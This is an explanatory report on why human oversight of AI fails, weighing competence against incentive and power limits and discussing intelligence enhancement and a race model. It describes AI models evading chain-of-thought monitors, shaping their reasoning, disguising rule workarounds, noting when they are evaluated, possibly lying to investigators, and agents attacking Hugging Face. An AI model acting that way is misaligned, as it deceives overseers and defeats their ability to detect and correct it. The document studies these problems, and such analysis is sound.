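# Diagnosing AI oversight failures: limits of competence against limits of incentive and power

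## What oversight failure means and which questions sort its causes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system, or the company that builds it, and to step in when something looks dangerous. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and AI developers run their own versions with monitoring engineers, safety teams and boards. When overseers fail to prevent harm, observers disagree about whether they didn't understand what they were looking at, or understood it well enough but lacked the power to act or had stronger incentives not to.

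An invented case shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. On a Thursday evening, the on-call responder at an AI company receives an alert that an AI agent under test has contacted a server it should not have contacted. The responder's manager has a release date of the following Monday, and the company releases the model that day. Within a week, the agent does the same thing on a customer's network and destroys data there.

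Several different failures could have produced the same outcome and most of the same records. The responder may have mistaken the alert for a logging fault and closed it. She may have understood it correctly but reported it in a channel that her manager never reads. The manager may have read the report and wanted to delay the release, but lost the argument to a vice-president who had already promised customers the date. Or the manager may have understood the report and had the authority to delay, but signed the release anyway because he would have lost a promotion by missing the date.

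The cause matters because each one needs a different remedy. The responder who misread the alert needs training, the one whose message led to no action needs a better reporting line, the manager who lost the argument needs a protected right to stop releases, and the one who signed needs different rewards. Some people propose intelligence enhancement, which means raising human cognitive ability by biological or technical means, as a way to survive advanced AI. It might well have helped with the misreading, but it is much less clear whether it would have helped with the other failures.

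### The terms

An overseer is a person or body responsible for noticing and stopping dangerous behaviour by an AI system or its developer, such as a monitoring engineer, a safety team, an executive, a board or a regulator. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe at least three layers of overseers: those who correct single outputs as they appear, those who watch the system's behaviour in aggregate and redesign or retrain it, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. They also hold that oversight never arises incidentally and somebody has to assign it, so a colleague who happens to walk past the screen is not an overseer.

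An oversight failure is a case in which harm, or a serious risk of it, occurred even though an overseer was responsible for preventing it. This includes near misses but excludes harm that nobody was responsible for preventing.

Four kinds of cause recur in oversight failures. A competence limit means the overseers missed the problem or misjudged what it meant because they lacked the intelligence, knowledge or skill. In an information-flow failure, one part of an organisation knew of the problem, but the part that could act did not. A power limit means an overseer understood the problem and wanted to act, but could not make the decision or could not make it hold. An incentive limit means an overseer understood the problem and could act, but had stronger reasons not to, such as meeting a release date, making money or protecting a career.

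Diagnosing a limit of power also requires separating formal authority, the official right to make a decision, from practical authority, the ability to enforce it. If every release requires a safety lead's signature, she has formal authority over releases, but she lacks practical authority if the company replaces safety leads who refuse to sign.

These labels only make sense for a particular overseer at a particular moment. When the vice-president overrules the manager, the manager's limit is power. The vice-president's limit is incentive, if she understood the report. A statement like "the company had an incentive problem" can be true without identifying who knew what.

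### Intelligence is only one part of competence

Overseers who are not competent enough may lack knowledge, skill, attention or intelligence. Knowledge is having the relevant facts, such as what normal network traffic looks like. Skill is ability gained by practising a task, and attention is looking at the right thing at the right time. Intelligence, in the sense that matters for enhancement, is the ability to solve an unfamiliar problem using what one already knows. An employer can fix a shortage of knowledge or skill by training or hiring, and a shortage of attention by hiring more people, shortening shifts or improving the alerts.

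Good training can also make up for much of a lack of raw ability. In *The Winds of Change*, a 1977 talk to American corporate trainers, Mager described a US Navy course in computer flowcharting. Only about 60 per cent of students with low mathematical aptitude had reached the required standard under the old course, but after a redesign they reached it as well as the high-aptitude students did. Mager added that this did not make the two groups equally competent in general. Flowcharting also has known right answers, unlike recognising a failure that nobody has seen before, so the example supports training for familiar problems but offers little evidence about novel ones.

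Inattention seems to be the cause of oversight failure that greater intelligence is least likely to fix. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that when an automated system works reliably, it is rational for the person watching it to turn to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this becomes a habit, which earlier researchers named "learned carelessness". A more intelligent overseer has the same reasons to stop watching, and may have more interesting tasks to turn to.

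Limits of intelligence still explain a substantial part of oversight failure. Gaube and colleagues list reliance on mental shortcuts among the basic constraints on oversight, and accept that in some settings oversight may be beyond human ability. Where that is so, neither training nor recruitment will solve the problem.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues say the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They identify four conditions a person needs to do that, and consider an overseer effective if and only if all four hold.

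Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button provides it, but a broken one does not, and neither does a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options and, in a footnote, distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive. That distinction separates two of the causes above, because a manager with only a pseudo-option faces a power limit, while one who has a real option but finds it unattractive faces an incentive limit.

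Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, which risks are near, which interventions exist and what each would do. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind wanders.

The last condition, fitting intentions, means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests no more than their due weight. An overseer who meets every other condition can still fail this one because of a conflicting interest. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must monitor an AI hiring system for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict when the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

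On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An overseer who lacked knowledge or power therefore has an excuse, but one who lacked only the right intentions does not. This gives people under investigation a motive to describe a choice as a misunderstanding.

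Sterz and colleagues do not list competence as a fifth condition. They reason that a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so the other conditions already cover competence. But their condition of epistemic access is too coarse for sorting causes. Both the responder who misread the alert and the manager who never received the report lacked epistemic access, yet the two cases need different remedies.

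Gaube and colleagues build on the earlier paper and make finer distinctions. They divide monitoring into whether the right information is available, whether the overseer detects it, and whether she interprets it correctly. Intervention depends on the overseer's capability and on feasibility, meaning whether an intervention is available and workable in the circumstances. They break capability down into authority, expertise, willingness, situation awareness (a correct understanding of what is going on) and coordination with others who share the job.

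| Cause | Conditions in Sterz and colleagues | Elements in Gaube and colleagues | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence limit | Epistemic access; self-control, where attention lapses | Detection, interpretation, expertise, situation awareness | The responder takes the alert for a logging fault |
| Information-flow failure | Epistemic access of the person who could act | Information availability, coordination | The manager never sees the report |
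| Power limit | Causal power | Authority, feasibility | The vice-president overrules the manager |
| Incentive limit | Fitting intentions | Willingness; also the cost of intervening | The manager signs to protect his promotion |

The fit is imperfect in two ways. Gaube and colleagues define authority as access or permission that the organisation has granted, which covers only formal authority; practical authority is closer to causal power. They also count an intervention's economic cost and reputational harm as part of its feasibility, as though an expensive or damaging delay were partly unavailable. That may be reasonable for designing an oversight system, but in a diagnosis it blurs the distinction in dispute, because "we could not afford to stop" is how the person responsible would describe an incentive limit.

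### The questions, in order

With the terms in place, an investigator can take a case through six questions.

1. Did anyone notice? If not, the next thing to check is whether there was anything to notice. When the company never collected the relevant log, the overseer had no cue to miss, and the inquiry moves to whoever decided what to collect. When the alert appeared in front of a responder who overlooked it, the cause is a competence limit, probably one of attention or skill.

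2. Did they understand what it meant? A "no" is a competence limit in the fullest sense. It matters whether a short briefing would have been enough, in which case the responder lacked knowledge, or whether the problem was new to everybody, in which case intelligence becomes a serious candidate. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it, makes this question easy to answer too harshly. A "yes" clears that overseer of a competence limit, though not the colleagues further along.

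3. Did the knowledge reach someone with authority? If not, the case is an information-flow failure. The understanding has to arrive along with the message: an executive who receives forty pages of raw logs has not received a warning.

4. Could that person act? A "no" is a power limit. The test is practical authority, so a right of veto that the company would have ignored earns a "no" here. So does an option that expired before anyone could use it. A "yes" leaves the decision with that person.

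5. Did that person choose not to? A "yes" points to an incentive limit, provided the person saw the danger correctly. Someone who honestly thought the risk was tiny belongs back at question 2. A "no" means that the person tried and it did not work, either because the intervention was the wrong one (competence) or because somebody reversed it (power).

6. Would smarter people in the same posts have changed the result? This is a narrow form of the substitution test, which asks whether a different person with the same information and pressures would have acted differently. A "yes" makes intelligence enhancement a possible remedy, though perhaps a slow and expensive one if training would have done the same work. If the answer is "no", enhancement would not have prevented this failure, whatever else it might be good for.

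Questions 2 and 5 are the hardest to tell apart because a wrong estimate and a weak incentive can lead to the same decision. Suppose the manager delays the release whenever p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the alert is a real problem, H is the harm if it is, and C is the loss from delaying. If the true values are p = 0.1, H = 50 and C = 3, the expected harm is 5, so he should delay. A manager who misjudges the probability as 0.02 gets an expected harm of 1 and releases. A manager who has the probability right but personally feels only a fifth of the harm also releases, because 0.1 × 10 is also 1. Better reasoning would change only the first manager's decision, by correcting his estimate.

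In practice the two errors also reinforce each other. Gaube and colleagues note that what overseers expect to lose by intervening affects how they interpret the evidence, so a manager who badly needs the release may come to believe the 2 per cent figure. Powerlessness may have a similar effect. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on responsibility for a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one. This finding concerns how people felt, not what they knew, but it suggests that an overseer's statement that she "didn't really understand" is weak evidence of a competence limit.

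A case can also fail at several points, so the investigator should not stop at the first "no". Suppose the responder misread the alert. The investigator should still ask what would have happened had she read it correctly. If the manager would have released the model anyway, a better responder would only have shifted the failure to the manager's decision.

### An older rule, and where it misleads

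Corporate trainers have had a test for this sort of problem since 1970, when Robert Mager and Peter Pipe published their method of performance analysis. Mager traced it to experience in Europe in the mid-1960s and to the worry that trainers who agreed to every request would often apply training to problems it could not solve. The handbook chapter *Selection, Training, and Development of Personnel* (2016) gives their question as "Could they do it if their lives depended on it?" If the answer is no, the person needs training. If it is yes, the chapter attributes the problem to poor support from the working environment or poor motivation.

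The mistake the rule guards against seems to be common. ATD's *Not Everything Is a Nail* (2013), a blog post from the American association of corporate trainers, reports that participants in one set of workshops estimated that 15 to 50 per cent of the training in their own organisations was misguided. The figure is rough, because these are guesses by people who had signed up for a workshop on making training work. Still, proposals for smarter overseers may reflect the same habit of answering every failure with more ability.

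When applied to oversight, the rule can give the wrong diagnosis whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The overruled manager could not stop the release even if his life depended on it, because the decision is not his. The answer is "no", so under the rule he needs training, even though he already understood everything. The inattentive responder would investigate an alert properly if she were told her life depended on it, so the answer is "yes" and the rule attributes her failure to an obstacle or a bad incentive. But she would then know which alert matters, and picking that one out of the hundreds she sees in a week was the hard part of her job. A "no" also leaves open whether the person lacked knowledge, which training supplies, or intelligence, which it mostly does not.

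The trouble comes from using the one question alone, which Mager and Pipe did not do. In a flowchart adapted from the 1984 edition of their book, *Analyzing Performance Problems*, the analyst also checks whether good performance brings punishment, whether poor performance brings rewards, and whether obstacles stand in the way.

Health researchers use a version that separates the causes better. *Protocol for the evaluation of a quality-based pay for performance scheme*, a plan for a study of health facilities in Liberia, distinguishes what health workers know how to do, what their equipment and medicines allow them to do, and what they actually do. *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, a study of rural clinics in south-western China, measured all three. The researchers tested providers' knowledge with a written case, checked whether the clinic's pharmacy stocked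 the medicines they prescribed for it, and then observed how the same providers treated standardised patients, people trained to present as ill. A provider who passes the written case, has the medicines in stock and still treats the patient badly does not need more training. An AI company could use drills to run the same comparison on its own overseers. After a real incident, investigators have to reconstruct all three from whatever people wrote down at the time.

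## The view that overseers fail because they do not understand enough

A drill can test overseers only on problems that somebody already knows how to solve. The strongest advocates of intelligence enhancement worry about the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI far more capable than people that still does what its builders intend. Nobody knows how to solve it. These advocates think an overseer asked to approve such a system today could not tell a sound plan from one that only looks sound, no matter how honest she was or how much authority she had.

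### The case for smarter people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they say that the alignment problem looks solvable in principle but that people are nowhere near solving it. Most of their argument depends on a second claim, that people are not yet intelligent enough for their belief in a solution to be good evidence that it works.

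Yudkowsky and Soares use alchemy as an example. Knowing how to turn lead into gold, which nuclear physics does allow, should feel different from merely thinking one knows, yet the alchemists reliably fooled themselves. Later scientists have clung to pet theories long after the evidence turned against them. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to people being "insufficiently savvy, careful, and self-aware", not to a law of nature. In most fields the mistake does little harm, because an experiment fails and somebody tries again. They expect no second attempt with superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at practically everything, because they think a misaligned one would kill everybody.

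If few proposed safety plans would work, an overseer must be very accurate for her approval to be reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 10,000 plans would work, and a reviewer approves 90 per cent of the plans that would work and 10 per cent of those that would not. She approves 90 good plans and 990 bad ones, so an approved plan has about an 8 per cent chance of working. To raise that to 90 per cent, she would have to cut her rate of wrong approvals a hundredfold, to one bad plan in a thousand. A slightly better reviewer would not be enough, which may be why Yudkowsky and Soares want people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.

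Einstein matters to them because he worked out general relativity from very little experimental evidence. They hope that somewhat more able people would notice when they were rationalising, and would get to where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed". Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the obvious alternative of having AI systems do the alignment research. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best researchers would already be capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its proposals. Enhanced people would at least have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not experts in biotechnology and call the prospects of using it to produce such people very uncertain.

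Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement himself and so has a stake in the answer, makes a broader case in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. The title refers to human intelligence amplification and existential risk, here the danger that AI destroys humanity. One of his arguments is a reversal test. He thinks making people less intelligent plainly would not reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best possible one, so more intelligence probably reduces the risk. But anyone who thinks clever people are speeding up dangerous AI will reject the first step, because they think having fewer clever people would slow it down. The test therefore only convinces people who already agree on the disputed point.

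His argument about one-shot problems is better. Good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, just as operating on a patient takes more knowledge than cutting him with a knife. People can acquire such knowledge by trial and error only if they survive the errors. A team that just wants to build a powerful AI can learn from repeated failures, but he thinks a team that wants to build a safe one gets a single attempt and has to foresee the problems by theory. "You can't let reality do your thinking for you," he writes. If he is right, extra intelligence helps the careful team more than the reckless one.

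Benson-Tilsen's claim most relevant to oversight is that most leaders of AI development don't want everyone to die, and would not want to build the technology if they understood where it leads. More able people work out consequences sooner, as when someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. On this account, enhancement would produce research leaders who see which plans will fail and refuse to carry them out. It would also produce many outsiders who are visibly more able than the builders and almost all opposed to them, and whose warnings would be hard to dismiss as ignorance.

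He admits that very intelligent people can also talk themselves into false beliefs. He answers that people deceive themselves easily about remote, abstract dangers but much less easily about close, concrete ones. People recoil from a needle that has just been in someone with HIV, although the virus is invisible, because they understand transmission well enough to feel the danger. A better understanding of AI might make its risks feel as concrete. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence that it happens. He also assumes that AI leaders build AI because they misunderstand the danger. People who blame incentives deny this.

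### Why past cases may be a poor guide

People who hold this view argue that the decisive failures lie ahead, with systems that people can no longer follow, and that overseers' competence will matter more then than it has so far. They do not have to claim that the failures of 2023 to 2026 came from a lack of understanding. In those years, people could usually work out afterwards much of what an AI system had done by reading its logs and written reasoning.

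Known cases also probably undercount the failures that happen because overseers do not understand enough. A failure is documented only if somebody eventually recognises it, so when overseers misjudge a system and nobody finds out, there is no case to study. Nobody can tell from the known cases how large the undercount is.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describe how such a failure could happen if AI agents did more and more of the alignment research. Much of that research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. Even if the agents sabotaged nothing, their work could contain errors that people tend to miss, and researchers could combine it into a safety assessment that was too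 optimistic. A company could then deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks reliably the first time, and that training them on human approval will not achieve this, because approval does not show that the work is correct.

This view is hard to test against the past because it predicts that the future will be different. But it also implies that AI systems should already be getting harder to understand and that people should already have trouble judging systems that know more than they do, both of which researchers can measure.

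### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many current AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, OpenAI says that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which another model, called the monitor, has to judge Astra's conduct on a task. It might have to decide, for instance, whether a planted hint swayed Astra's answer or whether Astra cheated on a coding problem. OpenAI compares the monitor's answer with the known truth. The score reflects both how often the monitor catches the behaviour and how often it correctly clears runs where the behaviour did not occur. Across most lengths of reasoning, Astra scored lower than Sol both when the monitor read only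 the chain of thought and when it saw everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only its actions, though in one test this was because Astra hid a violation less skilfully than Sol did.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which were also more often nearly empty. The gap narrowed when it wrote more. Astra can also do more without written reasoning, and OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold.

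Astra also has more control over what its chain of thought contains. The news site Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1 per cent in Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra. Forkast calls the rise an improvement, but OpenAI considers it undesirable because a monitor can place less trust in reasoning that the model can shape. The cause is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that a new design leaves part of Astra's reasoning outside natural language, and that OpenAI researchers thought the first press report of this had caused undue alarm. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the new design does not explain the increase in control.

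Astra evaded monitors mainly in tests where OpenAI had instructed it to, and OpenAI found it more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. But Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

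The trend supports the claim that understanding is getting harder, but it supports enhancement less clearly. Even a brilliant reader cannot interpret reasoning that the model never wrote down. She might invent another way of looking inside the model, which is an argument for having brilliant researchers. A sharper reader would help with some of the other difficulties. On one set of coding tasks, for example, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, where Sol had more openly called it a way round the rules.

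### Weaker judges and stronger models

Scalable oversight is the field of research on how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge decides between them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people recruited online. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, saw arguments from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

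When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, participants' accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is not a reliable change, but they became more confident. When two copies of the model argued against each other, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Combining several people's answers after a debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

Even after a debate, individual judges did only a little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which fits the competence view. But the improvement came from a better procedure rather than better judges, and the participants lacked knowledge of obscure subjects, which they could have learned about in an afternoon's reading. The task was also simple compared with overseeing an AI company, and Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them.

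AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation from code and logic tasks in which one AI proposed an answer and another criticised it. The criticism helped a weaker judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Three of five pairings met both conditions and improved. In the other two, the judge checked far less once a critic was present, and the debate made no difference.

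An overseer's ability also affects which kind of help works. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI advisers settle their disagreement step by step. The weakest AI judge did 6.3 per cent better on average with the cooperative format, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse, probably because they could learn from the conflict in a debate. This result comes from a single pair of advisers.

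All these methods depend on the judge recognising a flaw when somebody points it out, which is doubtful even for professionals. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage on questions with known answers. It cites earlier findings that trained judges misjudge statistics and let an initial figure sway them.

### When the investigators depend on an AI

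In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation that followed is the clearest real example of a competence limit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the agents' conduct. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

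Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR writes that it "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied" or deliberately gave a misleading picture. The investigators saw no specific case of lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed one. They did catch ordinary mistakes, some only after a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators had a different agent review the episode, that agent suggested that the first account might have been too harsh.

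This uncertainty reflects purely a limit of competence, because none of the other causes can explain it. The investigators wanted to know the truth, and METR took no payment for the assessment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Whatever the limits on their access elsewhere, the investigators had the transcripts they needed. They were also free to reject an analysis they distrusted. They still could not tell whether the account they were reading was honest, and neither more authority nor a different reward would have changed that.

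METR's investigation is less clear as evidence for enhancing overseers' intelligence. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors its analysis agents made, so ordinary intelligence was apparently enough for most of the reading. But the investigators had only six days, so they had to rely on agents they could not fully check.

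### Time, attention and the limits of intelligence

Faster thinking would have done little to speed up the reading alone. If each of the 1,300 transcripts were only a million tokens long, they would total about a billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 65,000 hours to read them, or more than thirty working years, and someone who read twice as fast would still need about sixteen.

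People also get worse at supervising as they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and keeps asking for permission, until the user approves requests without paying much attention. The user's own skills also fade because the agent now does the work. Expertise protects against this only partly, because experienced developers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. If a company then trains its systems on these approvals, it may reward actions that tired users approved without checking carefully.

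This is a position paper that relies partly on users' own reports and early findings. But the mechanism, like learned carelessness, affects intelligent people too. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors to test whether the overseer is still alert, and regular practice without AI assistance. A company could introduce all of these with its existing staff.

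Another AISI paper, *AI alignment is a human problem* by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened otherwise), and verification limited by the supervisor's expertise. Greater intelligence should help with counterfactual reasoning and verification. It might help with bias, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that more capable people would catch themselves rationalising. It would do less for attention, and there is no obvious reason it would settle disagreements about values.

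Benson-Tilsen would give intelligence a larger role. When people say that humanity needs wisdom more than cleverness, he replies that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks, and that even values depend on understanding. By the same reasoning, designing a review system that tired people can operate is a hard problem that abler people would solve better. That is probably true, and it is a reason to put a few very able people in charge of the design, but it is little reason to think that everyone who watches the alerts needs to be abler.

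Benson-Tilsen gives a similar reply to the objection that enhancement would speed up dangerous work because many of the new geniuses would go into building more powerful AI. He calls the objection valid, but argues that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous research, that is itself a central source of the risk, and fixing it may be hard enough to require more intelligence too. He adds that a world with millions of geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to want superhuman AI. Both replies are weak on timing, because an enhanced graduate could join an AI company in her twenties, while reforming the society that steered her there might take generations. He leaves the full case that enhancement could raise the risk to later parts of his series.

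Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the timing problem by requiring governments to halt the race to superintelligence first. They say explicitly that enhancement is not a plan for surviving a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, but a halt would give enhanced researchers years or decades to work. They concede that a group of enhanced people could still have incentive problems and principal-agent problems, which arise when someone acting on another's behalf has different interests, and they think it reasonable to worry that the group might seize power. They expect these problems to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. People of ordinary intelligence would have to build that institution and bring about the halt, against the interests of the companies now in the race.

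## The view that overseers fail because of incentives and lack of power

Many critics of the AI companies think incentives and lack of power explain most of what goes wrong. In their view, the people building advanced AI know it is dangerous and keep saying so, but what happens next depends on competition, money and who controls the decision. A more intelligent overseer might see the danger sooner but would face the same rivals and release date.

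### What people inside the companies say

Much of the evidence dates from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (Financial Express, 2026), Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but kept building AI because they were "locked in a race to get there first", believing nobody else would act responsibly. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He thought the risk from present models was low, but said Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

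Coxon's colleagues don't seem to have been surprised. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Irish Times, 2026) quotes one Anthropic employee's message to others: "It's what we've all been saying." *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 staff at the major AI companies had already signed a petition in late July calling for a way to slow development. According to the same article, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had just appointed to its nonprofit board, did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

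The Irish Times also describes obstacles to a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to sell shares to the public within a year, both feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together, and Chinese start-ups had competitive models. Two months later, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* summarises Axios's reporting as a conflict between workers worried about the risks, some of whom wanted to pause training, and managers focused on keeping their competitive position.

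Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, puts this view most bluntly. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that OpenAI executives had put release dates ahead of two employees' warnings. Marcus then summed up the affair in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) as "Greedy company makes bad choice that causes chaos". In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), he complained that the government has left release decisions to "CEOs with enormous financial conflicts of interest".

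*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics of the company published in November, makes the argument about control. It finds a "structural conflict of interest" in OpenAI's governance, where almost the same people sit on the nonprofit's board and the company's, and calls it "never realistic" to expect such a company to put its mission ahead of profits. It also reports that OpenAI dissolved four safety-focused teams over about two years and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, holds more than $2 billion in personal stakes in companies doing business with OpenAI. These facts show that people had a motive to neglect safety, but not that the motive determined what happened in any particular case.

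California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further when he sued OpenAI the same month. He attributed the Hugging Face attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", though The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested his allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That reply fits either diagnosis. The labs might share the problem because they are competing with one another, or because nobody knows how to solve it.

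The testimony also has limits as evidence, because most of these people were describing a general danger, that superintelligence might kill everyone. Someone can believe that without knowing that a particular test is badly monitored this week. To show an incentive limit in a particular case, an investigator needs evidence that the person who made the decision understood that case. Staff who speak to reporters are also likely to be more worried than those who don't.

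### A race in which nobody makes a mistake

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used a small mathematical model to show that competition can lead to disaster even if everyone involved is rational and knows the odds.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

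A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, differences in ability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

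Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the winner's AI works with probability s either way and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, the added chance of disaster in races the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at

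s = μ/(en),

and where that comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Since the chance of disaster is 1 − s, it rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as ability matters more.

With e = 1 and μ = 2, if there are two teams, both choose s = 1 and run no risk. If there are five, each chooses s = 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster. None of the five has misjudged anything, and any team that took more care on its own would lower its expected payoff.

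### Why knowing more about rivals can be worse

Now suppose every team can see every capability. The most capable team always wins and only has to worry about the runner-up, which it leads by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it stays behind. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is s = Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is large enough.

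If e = 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the same two teams had known nothing, with μ = 2, both would have stayed at complete safety, because a small cut in safety was unlikely to change who won. Once they can see that the race is close, a small cut is much more likely to decide the winner. Information can also reveal a comfortable lead, but safety cannot go above 1, so comfortable leads cannot add enough safety to offset what is lost in close races.

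When a team knows only its own capability, it takes risks if it is weak, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. This is less dangerous than it sounds when ability matters a lot, since a weak team wins only if all the others are weak as well. The formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | e | μ | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
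| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
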